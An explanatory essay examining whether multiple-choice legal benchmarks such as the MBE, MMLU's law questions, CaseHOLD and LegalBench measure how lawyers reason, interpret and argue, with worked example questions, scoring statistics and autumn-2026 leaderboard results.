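# Whether multiple-choice benchmarks capture how legal professionals reason, argue and interpret texts

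## What does legal reasoning involve, and how does a multiple-choice test ask for it?

Legal reasoning means deciding what the law requires in a particular situation and giving reasons that another lawyer or a court can check. Lawyers do it when they advise clients, draft contracts and argue cases, and judges do it when they write judgments. People now also put legal questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text and reply in text. Researchers and companies compare these models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. Many legal benchmarks are set-answer tests, of which multiple choice is the most familiar kind. The taker picks an option, a label, or yes or no, and the answer is scored against a fixed key.

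Lawyers seldom choose from a set of given answers. A client asks an open-ended question that the lawyer has to answer in her own words, and a good answer depends on the reasons as much as on the result. People disagree about whether a high mark on a multiple-choice test shows that a model can also do this kind of work, and the disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of how lawyers reason.

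### The steps of a written analysis

American law schools teach students to analyse a problem in four steps, known as IRAC: issue, rule, application, conclusion. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 162 legal tasks for language models, illustrates the steps with a lawsuit against a company in a federal court. The company has its headquarters in California and a factory in Florida, and sells most of its goods in Texas. Whether the court may hear the case depends on which state the company belongs to, which depends on its "principal place of business".

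The issue is where that place lies. Here the court already has the question in front of it, but often nobody has stated it. The lawyer must then do issue spotting, which means finding, unprompted, the legal questions that a set of facts raises. The next step is rule recall, which means stating the legal rule that governs the question. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that a corporation's principal place of business is the place from which its senior officers direct its activities. In rule application, the lawyer works out what the rule implies for the facts. The chief executive and the board are senior officers, and they sit in California. The large sales in Texas do not matter under this rule, so the conclusion is California.

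An answer can reach the right conclusion without explaining how the rule applies to the facts. Guha and colleagues illustrate this with the sale of a bicycle. In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code governs sales of goods, while judge-made contract law governs services and land. Suppose a model answers that the Code applies "because the UCC governs all goods". The answer contains no error, but it omits the necessary inference that a bicycle is a good. A law-trained marker therefore marked the models separately for correctness and analysis. GPT-3.5, an early model, averaged 58.5 for correctness and 44.2 for analysis.

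Law students in Germany follow similar steps to those in America. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for marking written legal answers, describes how a student receives a set of facts and writes an opinion that states each question, defines the legal requirements, applies them to the facts and reaches a result. In both countries each step builds on the one before, so a student who misses the issue will probably get the later steps wrong too.

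### Readings, precedents and clients

IRAC works most smoothly when the rule has one meaning. Guha and colleagues recognise that lawyers need more than this, so they sort their tasks into six kinds of reasoning: the four IRAC steps, interpretation, and the understanding of legal argument. Legal interpretation is deciding what a statute, contract or precedent means when its wording allows more than one reading.

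The usual classroom example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, used it to separate a rule's clear cases from its doubtful ones, and Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, calls it "the most famous hypothetical in the common law world". In a version from the research project COHUBICOL, a scooter rider at the park gate wonders whether a scooter is a vehicle, and whether the word covers only faster machines. He decides that the ban is probably about cars and motorcycles, which endanger people on foot, and rides in. A police officer fines him. The two agree on the facts and the wording of the sign but disagree about what "vehicle" means, so each needs an argument from ordinary usage, the purpose of the ban or earlier court decisions.

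Arguing from earlier decisions is a skill in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a precedent binds later courts only where the facts of the new case are the same in all relevant respects, and much of the argument is about which respects are relevant. In one case, a person fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the court held the manufacturer liable although the two had no contract. The ruling could be read as covering drinks, anything people consume, or any product that can injure someone if its maker is careless. The answer has to come from the judgment as a whole, and sometimes the judgment leaves it open.

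A court may also distinguish a precedent, which means declining to follow it because the facts differ. Suppose a court has ruled that a person who receives trust property as a gift, in breach of the trust, must return it. A later court can let a recipient keep such a gift if she has since relied on it to her detriment, for example by pledging it for a loan. The later court may narrow the rule as long as its ruling keeps every factor in the old one and still supports the result of the old case.

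The weight of precedent depends on the legal system. In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, the decisions of higher courts are law, and a lower court must follow or distinguish them even if it thinks them wrong. Civil-law systems, which cover most of continental Europe and Latin America, are based on legislation and comprehensive codes. Judge Peter J. Messitte writes that a civil-law judge is free to ignore a higher court's ruling in an identical case, though in many countries lower courts tend to follow such rulings because they find the reasoning persuasive. Article 1 of the *Swiss Civil Code* (1907) requires the court to apply the statute, or custom if the statute has no provision. If there is no custom either, the court applies the rule it would make as a legislator, following established doctrine and case law.

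The contrast between civil law and common law is easy to exaggerate. Liu (2023), in *The Emergence of Binding Precedent*, records a long-standing claim that the two traditions are converging, with precedent gaining force in civil law and loosening in common law. Judges in both traditions have to interpret statutes, and scholars today see little difference in how they do it, according to *The Civil Law Tradition* (Stanford University Press).

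A lawyer must also answer the opponent's interpretation and advise the client on what to do. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended Chinese legal tasks, treats a reliable answer as one that combines rules, facts, reasoning and practical implications. *PLawBench* (2026), which draws on Chinese legal practice, adds that clients describe their problems vaguely, so the adviser must first work out what happened and what is in dispute.

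### One park, two questions

Suppose that a city fines a woman named Lena, who rode an electric scooter through a park. A multiple-choice question about her might look like this:

> A city ordinance provides: "No vehicles in the park." It defines a vehicle as "any motor-driven device that carries a person." Lena crosses the park on an electric scooter at walking pace, and an officer fines her. Is the fine lawful?
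>
> A. No, because Lena put nobody in danger.
> B. No, because Lena did not know that the ban covered scooters.
> C. Yes, because the scooter is a motor-driven device that carries a person.
> D. Yes, because an officer may fine anyone whose conduct seems unsafe.
>
> Key: C

Options A, B and D are distractors, wrong options meant to attract test-takers who don't know the answer. A attracts people who apply the ban's purpose instead of its definition. B attracts people who believe ignorance of the law is an excuse. D gives the right outcome for the wrong reason, so knowing that the fine stands is not enough to rule it out.

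The definition of "vehicle" ensures that the question has one right answer. Without it, option A would be the start of a reasonable argument but would still be marked wrong. By supplying the definition, the question's writer settles the only point on which two lawyers might have differed. The writer could instead leave the word undefined and ask which argument helps Lena most. That would still require some interpretation, but the right answer would be less certain.

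Now the same event as a request for a memo:

> Our client Lena, a courier, was fined 80 dollars for riding her electric scooter through the park. The ordinance reads "No vehicles in the park" and defines no terms. The council passed it after a delivery van injured a child. In 2015 the state's highest court upheld a fine against a man who rode a petrol moped there. In 2019 a trial court cancelled a cyclist's fine. Lena crosses the park ten times a day. Write a memo on what she should do.

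A lawyer writing a competent memo would note that "vehicle" has no definition and that the moped decision is the main obstacle, since it binds the court that will hear Lena's case. The lawyer would then work out what rule that decision set. If it covers anything with a motor, Lena loses. If it depended on the weight, speed or fumes of a moped, she can try to distinguish it. The cyclist's case helps her only a little, because a trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and a bicycle has no motor. The accident with the van suggests that the ban is aimed at large, dangerous machines, but the city will reply that a quiet scooter among children is dangerous too, and the lawyer has to answer that. A really good lawyer would also see that Lena's route to work matters far more than the 80 dollars, and would advise her to push the scooter until a court has ruled.

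| | Four-option question | Memo |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | Free: the question states it | The taker finds it, along with the problem of the daily route |
| Rule | Free, with a definition | The text is free; the taker works out what the two decisions stand for |
| Reading of "vehicle" | Free: the definition settles it | The taker chooses a reading and defends it |
| Application | The taker fits the scooter to the definition, or recognises the option that does | The taker compares the scooter with the moped and the bicycle |
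| The other side | Nothing to do | The taker states the city's best argument and answers it |
| Conclusion | The taker picks one of four; a blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time | The taker writes one, with a degree of confidence and advice |

Many multiple-choice questions provide less information than this one. A bar exam question, for example, often omits the rule, so the test taker has to recall it. The memo supplies both decisions, which a lawyer with a real client would have to find.

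The options themselves also help the test-taker. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that a list of options changes the task from producing a correct answer to telling it apart from wrong ones. They trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. On MMLU, a widely used general test with four options per question, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

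Two test takers could give Lena opposite advice in the memo and both deserve high marks. Nagl reports that under German examination law, an examiner may not mark a defensible solution as wrong if the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons.

### How answers become scores

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In Lena's multiple-choice question, the task is to choose an option and the metric is the share of correct choices. The phenomenon might be legal reasoning, or something much narrower, such as the ability to apply a definition. They reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from all fields and found that 40.0% used multiple choice at least in part and 81.3% used exact matching against a fixed answer.

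A program can score a multiple-choice test by comparing each chosen letter with the answer key and counting the matches. Guessing inflates the count. A test taker who knows the answers to 60% of four-option questions and guesses blindly on the rest will score about 70%, because a quarter of the remaining 40% will be right by luck.

A marker has to read a memo, and usually scores it against a rubric, a list of criteria written by experts. A rubric for Lena's memo might give two points for noticing that the ordinance leaves "vehicle" undefined, three for comparing the scooter with the moped, one for noting the limited weight of the cyclist's case, two for answering the city and two for advice about the daily route. A memo that does everything except advise Lena on her route earns eight out of ten. *PLawBench* averages 21 such criteria per consultation task and 23 per drafting task.

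Human experts can apply a rubric, but they are slow and expensive, so benchmark makers often use a model judge, a language model that marks other models' answers. The judge receives the question, the answer and usually a rubric or reference solution. It decides which points the answer meets, and a program can add them up. Some judges work without a reference, and others only compare two answers and pick the better one. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares rubric marks with such pairwise choices on legal work, the field has no settled standard.

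Reliability, one of two properties that determine how much any of these scores is worth, is the degree to which a test would give the same result with other questions or other markers. An answer key removes variation in marking, but the choice of questions still matters. If a model gets 70 out of 100 randomly drawn questions right, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so a rival with 73 may have scored higher only because the questions drawn happened to suit it. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that changing the order of the options can also change a model's score. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

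Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. A test can be perfectly reliable without being valid. If markers scored Lena's memo by counting its words, they would all get the same number, but it would not measure her legal ability. APA's *Validity*, a chapter of the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, explains at the outset that validity belongs to a particular use of a score, not to the test itself. The same multiple-choice score may be good evidence that a model knows the rules of contract law but poor evidence that it can advise a client.

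### Level, order and ability

Comparisons of multiple-choice tests and essays can go wrong by mistaking one kind of agreement for another. For example, four models might score 88, 81, 74 and 69% on a multiple-choice test and 61, 66, 48 and 45%, respectively, on essays about the same law.

The level gap is the difference between a model's marks in the two formats. Here the gaps are 27, 15, 26 and 24 points, so using set-answer marks to predict essay marks would overestimate all four models. The gaps don't show how much of the difference comes from missing skill, since guessing raises set-answer marks and strict marking lowers essay marks.

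The rank correlation measures, from −1 to 1, how closely two tests put the same takers in the same order. The common version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of takers and d is the difference between a taker's two ranks. In the example, only the top two models change places, so Σd² is 2, n is 4, and the correlation is 0.8. A buyer who used the multiple-choice ranking to find the best essay writer would still have picked the wrong model. The rank correlation can also be perfect when the level gap is large. Nagl makes the same point about marking, where grades that are all three points too high leave the ranking intact but change who passes. Chandak and colleagues accept that a flawed test could in principle still rank models correctly, but when they removed the options from general benchmarks, the rankings of several models changed significantly.

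Even a rank correlation of 1 would not show that the two formats measure the same ability. Among schoolchildren of different ages, shoe size and vocabulary produce much the same ranking because both increase with age. Newer and larger language models tend to do better at almost everything, so tests of separate skills could rank them alike. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* warns that a common leaderboard does not by itself establish a common underlying ability. Comparing models of similar general strength would give better evidence, as would making a change that ought to improve only one skill, such as extra training on multiple-choice questions. If multiple-choice scores then rose but the memos stayed as weak as before, the two formats would be measuring different things.

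## Which legal benchmarks use set answers, and where do scores stand?

Would-be lawyers in most US states take the Multistate Bar Examination (MBE), the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. Researchers also give the MBE to language models, and it became known outside the law when GPT-4 was tested on the exam in 2023. Candidates answer 200 questions in six hours, which leaves less than two minutes for each. According to *Preparing for the MBE*, a guide from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), 175 of the questions are scored, 25 from each of seven subjects such as contracts, evidence and torts. The examiners are trying out the other 25 for future exams, and candidates cannot tell which they are. Each question has four options, and candidates must pick the best one. There is no penalty for wrong answers, so guessing never lowers a score.

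According to The Bar Examiner's *MBE Test Development*, the examiners aim to find out how well a candidate can apply basic legal principles and legal reasoning to given facts. In a practice question in the same style, from Helix Bar Review's *Helix Simulated Mini Bar Exam Answers* (2025), a homeowner makes a proposal to a neighbor at a definite price, and a friend tries to accept it. The candidate must decide whether the homeowner and the friend have a contract. The four options are yes, because the price was reasonable; yes, because the price was definite; no, because the proposal was meant for the neighbor; and no, because nobody may make an offer to more than one person.

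The correct answer is that the proposal was meant for the neighbor. To choose it, the candidate has to remember that only the person an offer is made to can accept it, and notice that the friend is not that person. Knowing that there is no contract only narrows the choice to two options. The wrong one of those two is a false rule, since an offer can be made to the public at large.

The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination is replacing the old bar exam. Its first sitting, in July 2026, had 2,640 candidates in ten jurisdictions (NCBE, *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination*, 2026), and examiners will give the old exam for the last time in February 2028 (NCBE, *NextGen Bar Exam Jurisdictions*). Stand-alone multiple-choice questions fill about 40% of the new exam's time. They can have four to six options and more than one correct answer (NCBE,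 *About the Multiple-Choice Questions*), which makes guessing harder. A candidate who picks two of six options at random has a one in fifteen chance of choosing the right pair.

Many models have been tested on bar-style questions through MMLU, the general test from the previous section. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) introduced the test, which covers 57 subjects. Professional law is the largest, with more than 1,500 questions. In one question, a salesman ignores a sign warning salesmen to stay away and drives up a hermit's driveway, where a buried explosive injures him. Can he recover damages from the hermit? The options are yes, unless the hermit meant only to deter intruders; yes, if the hermit was responsible for the explosive; no, because the salesman ignored the sign; and no, if the hermit reasonably feared intruders.

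The second option is correct. The question doesn't state the rule that an owner may not use force likely to kill or maim just to keep trespassers out. Anyone who knows that rule can see that neither the warning sign nor the hermit's wish only to deter helps him. His fear doesn't justify a trap either, because it could injure a salesman as easily as a burglar.

### Holdings and labels

CaseHOLD, which Zheng, Guha and colleagues published in 2021, has more than 53,000 questions taken from US court decisions. When American judges cite a case, they often add its holding, the point of law it decided, in brackets after the citation. Each question leaves out one of these summaries, and the test taker has to pick from five options the one the judge wrote. The other four are holdings from other citations, which a program chose for their similar wording.

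In an invented item in this format, a judge could write that selling most of its goods in Texas does not make a company a citizen of Texas, and cite *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*. One option is that a corporation's principal place of business is where its senior officers direct its activities. Another is that a national bank is a citizen of the state where it has its main office. A third is that a partnership has the citizenship of all its partners. All three are real US Supreme Court holdings, but only the first, from *Hertz*, fits the sentence about sales. A taker who has never heard of the case could find it by matching the topic.

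CaseHOLD is also one of seven datasets in LexGLUE, a collection from Chalkidis and colleagues. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put the size of LexGLUE at about 235,000 items. The other six datasets are classification tasks, in which the taker labels a text. In one, for example, the label is the article of the European Convention on Human Rights that a state has violated. Hu and colleagues group multiple choice and classification together as "decision tasks", separate from tasks in which a model writes text.

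*Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) examines classification benchmarks whose labels come from the records that courts publish with their decisions. Sometimes the text the model reads contains the label, so the model can score well just by finding it. Bar questions rarely have this problem. To check for it, *Multi-Legal-Bench* recommends running a keyword search with no model and testing the model again with the label names blanked out.

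### LegalBench

LegalBench's 162 tasks come from lawyers as well as computer scientists. Guha and colleagues issued a call for tasks in August 2022 and vetted the submissions for legal correctness. Academics, practising lawyers and computational legal researchers contributed, and all became authors of the paper. Contributors wrote some tasks from scratch and drew others from existing public datasets or from data that legal scholars had coded by hand for earlier research but never released. One of the public datasets was CUAD, a set of long contracts with notes marking each type of clause. Guha and colleagues split it into short yes-or-no tasks, one for each type.

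Of LegalBench's 162 tasks, 155 have set answers. In 112 of these the model decides between two answers, in 8 it assigns one or more of several labels, and the other 35 are multiple choice in the strict sense. The remaining 7 tasks require text in the model's own words. People often use "multiple choice" loosely to describe the whole benchmark.

The tasks fall into six categories:

| Category | Tasks | Example | Expected answer | Marking |
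|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue spotting | 16 | Does a forum post about a demand for bank records concern public benefits? | Yes | Fixed key |
| Rule recall | 5 | What must a group show to bring a class action in federal court? | Numerosity, commonality, typicality, adequacy | Fixed key, or a reference answer for free text |
| Rule application | 16, shared with rule conclusion | Explain which body of law governs the sale of a bicycle | An explanation that a bicycle is a good | By hand, for correctness and analysis |
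| Rule conclusion | 16 | Which body of law governs the sale? | The Uniform Commercial Code | Fixed key |
| Interpretation | 119 | Does a clause allowing access to the other party's data at all times give a right to audit? | Yes | Mostly fixed key |
| Rhetorical analysis | 10 | Does a sentence from a judgment define a term? | Yes | Fixed key |

The counts add up to more than 162 mainly because rule application reuses the rule-conclusion tasks. Almost three quarters of the benchmark is interpretation, and most of that is reading clauses in contracts and merger agreements. A simple average over all tasks therefore mostly measures that one skill. The category names can also mislead. In the issue-spotting example, the question names the issue, so the model confirms it rather than finding it unprompted. Guha and colleagues also restricted the tasks to questions with objectively correct answers,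 and they warn that LegalBench is no help where "reasonable minds may differ".

Tasks with a fixed answer key were scored by balanced accuracy, which corrects for one answer being much more common than the others. Suppose 90 of 100 clauses contain no right to audit. A model that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the average of its scores on the clauses without the right (100%) and those with it (0%).

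Some free-text answers are also graded against a fixed key. In one rule-recall question, the model has to say where the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. The expected answer is Rule 4, which covers the first notice of a lawsuit. One model named Rule 5, which covers later papers, and mentioned Rule 4 only further down, for the summons and complaint. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, marked the answer incorrect, though it called the question tricky because it doesn't specify which notice is meant. A lawyer would probably ask the client which one they meant.

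### The scores in autumn 2026

Vals runs LegalBench on new models and publishes the results. On its 1 October 2026 leaderboard of 149 models, the top three were Claude Fable 5 with 88.56%, Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. The table includes some older models for comparison. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure text.

| Model | Version from | Rank | Score | Price, input / output |
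|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 1 | 88.56% | $10 / $50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 6 | 87.03% | $2 / $12 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 16 | 86.02% | $1.25 / $10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 33 | 84.32% | $1.25 / $10 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 72 | 82.21% | $2.50 / $10 |

GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 are ten months apart and differ by 2.5 points, though Claude Fable 5 costs five to eight times as much. Qwen 3.5 Flash is cheaper than both, at 10 cents for input and 40 cents for output, and scored 84.28%. Fifty-one models are within five points of the leader. The differences are larger further down the list, where Llama 2 7B scored 51.87% and the last model scored 32.97%.

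### What a narrow spread can mean

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives the leader's score a margin of ±0.33 points. The top three are 0.26 points apart, so their scores don't reliably rank them. The gap between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5 is several times the margin, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen.

The way a tester runs a benchmark can change which model scores higher. On the Vals leaderboard for LegalBench, GPT-5.4 scores 86.04% and GLM 5.2 scores 84.07%. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) ran LegalBench themselves for *Thomson*, a report on a model built by the information company Thomson Reuters, and found GPT-5.4 slightly behind, at 82.3% to GLM 5.2's 82.9%. Differences in prompt wording or in settings, such as how long a model may reason before it answers, could explain this. Guha and colleagues (2023) found that plain-language instructions beat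 technical ones by up to 21 points on some tasks. Newer models are probably less sensitive to wording, but even a small effect could reorder the top twenty.

Vals calls LegalBench "largely saturated", meaning most of its questions are now too easy to separate the best models. Scores on some tasks were already high in 2023, when GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 each averaged at least 88% on the 38 CUAD tasks. The best models now reach about 92% on issue spotting and rule conclusion, but none scores above 84% on rhetorical analysis.

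A ceiling would normally be close to 100%, however, and the leaders seem to have stopped at about 88%. The questions they miss may be hard, or the answer key may be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that one key in ten is wrong on a test of yes-or-no questions. A lawyer who answered every question correctly would then score 90%. If a model gives the right legal answer with probability *a*, its expected score is 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*), so a score of 88.56% would mean that the model was right 98.2% of the time. The wrong keys would also shrink every difference between models' scores by a fifth.

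LegalBench's real error rate is unknown, but the benchmark has faults. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) examined a LegalBench task in which the model calculates a tax bill. In one case the expected answer is $259,487, but the benchmark's marking program deletes decimal points, so it reads $259,487.13 as almost $26 million and rejects it. The released program accepted 8 or 9 of 96 answers from each of three models. After Xiao and Cai repaired it, it accepted 87 to 91 of the same answers, and the order of the models changed. The paper rescored only its own runs, so Vals's figures may be unaffected.

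Xiao and Cai also found a tax question that omits the tax rates needed to reach the keyed answer. They found no wrong labels when they checked the tasks about which court may hear a case. They warn that their selected cases cannot establish an error rate for a whole benchmark. For MMLU, Gema and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Are We Done with MMLU?* that about 6.5% of questions are faulty.

The narrow spread in scores is weak evidence that the leading models are equally good at law. In early June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 led Vals's general index of model ability but ranked 51st on LegalBench with 83.57%, just behind an April 2025 preview of the small, cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two are unlikely to be equally useful to a lawyer. Chen and colleagues also ran ten models on a set of longer legal assignments from Harvey, a legal-technology company. The models' scores ranged from 76.8% to 84.3% on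 LegalBench and from 55.5% to 86.9% on the assignments, and the model with the best LegalBench score did worst on the assignments. A LegalBench score can rule out a weak model, but it is a poor way to choose among strong ones.

### Which legal tests companies still report

LegalBench is still widely used as a public benchmark. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers it in its law section, along with a test called CaseLaw. Thomson Reuters reports it as one of ten legal tests, which include summarisation, contract understanding and research. Scores on MMLU's law questions have become hard to find in published results. Vals, for example, reports a score of 91.50% for Claude Fable 5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, but gives no separate figure for law.

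Legal-technology companies increasingly write their own tests, usually as assignments. Harvey released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026, and *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports how models from the main developers did on it. Vals AI now publishes a leaderboard for its own version, *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026). LegalOn, which sells contract-review software, compared 11 models in 3,282 head-to-head contract reviews, according to its chief executive in *What Legal AI Benchmarks Reveal That Model Names Don’t* (Lewis).

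Some of the evidence from companies is much thinner. OpenAI's release page for GPT-6 Astra quotes Harvey's head of applied research praising the model's handling of complex legal tasks. Legora, a competitor of Harvey, planted four errors in a set of accounts and reported that the model found them all, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* (2026). As the article points out, this tested the model on numbers more than on complex legal text.

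## Why do critics say that set answers leave out interpretation and argument?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Many people wondered whether such models would replace lawyers. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024) replied in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* that "it is not a lawyer's job to answer bar exam questions all day". Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues (2025) quote the remark in *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* when explaining why law is hard for AI.

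This criticism combines four complaints. The options may reveal the issue to the test taker. An answer key needs one right answer, but lawyers often work on questions with several defensible ones. Markers look only at the choice, although much of a lawyer's work is giving reasons. And the question leaves out the client, the opponent and the procedure. Better questions can address some of these complaints, but others apply almost as much to essay exams.

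### The critics and their evidence

Kapoor and colleagues base their criticism on construct validity. A licensing exam relies on the assumption that people who can answer its questions have also acquired other skills. Kapoor and colleagues find that assumption doubtful for people and unfounded for language models, which have read so many similar problems that they may reach the answer by a shortcut. They add that the bar exam gives too much weight to knowledge of the law, which is what models are best at, and too little to practical skills. They did not test this argument with an experiment. It also dates from the time of GPT-4, and later models reason much better. But a strong model's bar score is still evidence about its other legal skills only if the two are correlated, which the score alone can't show.

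Kapoor and colleagues also sort legal tasks by how easy they are to evaluate. Lawyers can agree on the right label when the task is to sort requests for help by area of law, but there is no single correct way to write a court filing, because reasonable people choose different strategies. They think the tasks that would change the profession most are also the hardest to test.

Kelsall, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models*, looked at how researchers turn legal work into tasks for large language models (LLMs). They searched Scopus, a database of peer-reviewed research, for phrases such as "LLMs in law". After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, they had 140 papers published from March 2023 until February 2025.

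Of the 24 studies that predicted court judgments, 23 used classification, usually a choice between two verdicts such as guilty and not guilty. Only six asked for any reasoning. Studies that checked documents for breaches of the law also typically asked for a yes or no. Kelsall and colleagues suspect that researchers recast legal work as classification because the usual metrics suit it.

The review's figures are less one-sided for systems that answer legal questions, where more than half of the studies asked for long answers and about a fifth used classification. Its search was also narrow, using four phrases in one database and including only papers in English. It describes how researchers set their tasks but does not compare how the same models perform in the two formats.

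Outside law, Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed gave any evidence of construct validity. They also write that multiple-choice formats "can be gamed" and rarely reflect real use, but they cite earlier work for this and did not test it.

### Do the options give the issue away?

Hart wrote that "fact situations do not await us neatly labeled, creased, and folded," but the options in a multiple-choice question often supply the labels. Suppose a builder asks a lawyer to recover an unpaid bill from seven years ago. The lawyer has to notice, without any prompt, that the time limit for suing may have passed. If a multiple-choice question about the builder includes the option "No, because the time limit has expired", the test taker only has to check the dates.

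Some evidence suggests that models have more trouble raising a point than getting it right. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice and essay questions from Taiwan's official legal exams. Two model judges compared each essay with the examiners' list of points. GPT-5, which got the most points fully right, had 166 of 580 fully right, 187 partly right and 42 wrong, and did not address the other 185. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also left out at least three times as many points as they got wrong.

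Multiple-choice options might have shown the models some of the points they missed. But a missed point can be a step in the argument or a detail of a rule, so the counts of missed points don't measure issue spotting alone.

The options in a multiple-choice question can also reveal very little, as in this example from the same collection. A widowed parent of two sons, B and C, gave B 1.5 million Taiwan dollars to study abroad and gave C the same amount to open a shop. The parent then died, leaving 3 million in cash. The test-taker must choose whether B inherits 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 or 2.5 million.

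None of the options mentions the gifts, and the test taker has to notice that the law may treat them differently. Taiwan's Civil Code counts a gift towards a business as an advance on the inheritance, while the answer key implies that a gift for study is not one. C's 1.5 million is therefore added back to the estate, bringing it to 4.5 million, or 2.25 million for each son. C has already received most of his share, so B takes 2.25 million of the cash.

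All 13 models got this wrong. Eleven chose 1.5 million, which results from either ignoring both gifts or counting both. The other two chose 0.75 million, which is what C receives.

The complaint therefore depends on the wording of the options. Options that include a reason ("No, because...") hint at the issue, but they also mark down a taker who reaches the right outcome for the wrong reason. Options that give only an outcome hide the issue but give that taker credit, unless the likely mistakes lead to wrong outcomes, as they do in the inheritance question. Even there, the taker can see from the question that the problem is the size of B's share. A lawyer advising B might also need to discuss tax, or a will that B hadn't thought to mention.

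### When competent lawyers disagree

Hart argued that a general word such as "vehicle" must have a core of settled meaning, or people could not use it to communicate. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes fall in what he called a penumbra of debatable cases. Deduction can't settle these cases, because the dispute is about whether the word in the rule covers the facts. Someone has to decide, and Hart thought the argument for a decision could be sound without being logically conclusive.

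An answer key works well when it is clear how a legal rule applies. When that is open to dispute, the key records one person's decision, and anyone who decided otherwise loses marks, however good their reasons.

How much this matters depends on the size of the penumbra. Hart accused the American legal realists, who stressed the freedom of judges, of exaggerating it. Most laws are clear enough that people follow them without much trouble, according to Pomona College's course notes *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020). The legal philosopher Lon Fuller doubted that even the core was safe. Schauer recounts Fuller's example, in which patriots want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it is not at all obvious that the ban on vehicles should keep it out.

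Lawyers probably see a disproportionate number of unclear cases, since people with clearly hopeless cases have little reason to pay to contest them. Experts can differ a great deal even on routine work. In a 2023 study by Ma and colleagues, which Kelsall and colleagues describe, experienced lawyers looked for conflicting clauses in contracts. They identified 43 conflicts, but only two of the lawyers made similar annotations. If a test had used any one lawyer's list as its answer key, most of the others would probably have failed.

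Koenecke and colleagues see a similar problem with labels for complex matters, such as which precedent controls a case or what kind of reasoning a judge used. Experts may dispute the concept itself, and the evidence may be spread over a whole document. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on when lawyers can rely on AI, the correct answer can depend on strategic objectives. A buyer's lawyer and a seller's lawyer may each be right to read the same clause differently.

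Some philosophers argue that hard cases can have a right answer. In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin (1978) imagined a statute that makes "sacrilegious" contracts invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom later sues to enforce it. The community is divided over whether signing on a Sunday is enough to make a contract sacrilegious. Few of the legislators had thought about that question when they voted, and they are now evenly split on it.

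Dworkin thought Tom's case might well have a right answer all the same. Lawyers treat a contract as either valid or invalid. To find out which, a judge should look for the political theory that best justifies the settled law and see which answer it supports. One theory is better than another if it fits more of the settled law or, when both fit equally well, if it is superior as a matter of political morality. A modern legal system has so many settled rules that Dworkin expected ties to be very rare.

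Dworkin's opponents argued that if reasonable lawyers still disagree when they know all the facts, neither answer can be true. In reply, he described a group of scholars who discuss David Copperfield as if he were a real person. They accept a claim about him if it explains what Dickens wrote better than its opposite does. Competent members of the group sometimes disagree, and none can prove the point to the rest, but they still have reasons to prefer one claim to another and can often tell a strong argument from a weak one.

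Even if Dworkin is right that Tom's case has a best answer, good lawyers will go on disagreeing about what it is. An examiner needs an answer she can defend to a strong candidate who chose the other one, and Dworkin accepts that no one can conclusively demonstrate the answer in such cases. His view fits better with a test that marks candidates on the strength of their arguments than with one that has set answers.

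The most direct reply to this complaint is that a question can ask what would help one side, as with Lena's scooter, without deciding who is right. A question about Tom and Tim could ask which fact would help Tim most:

- A court had held Sunday leases sacrilegious under an older statute with the same wording.
- Tim goes to church.
- Tom knew what day it was.
- The price was low.

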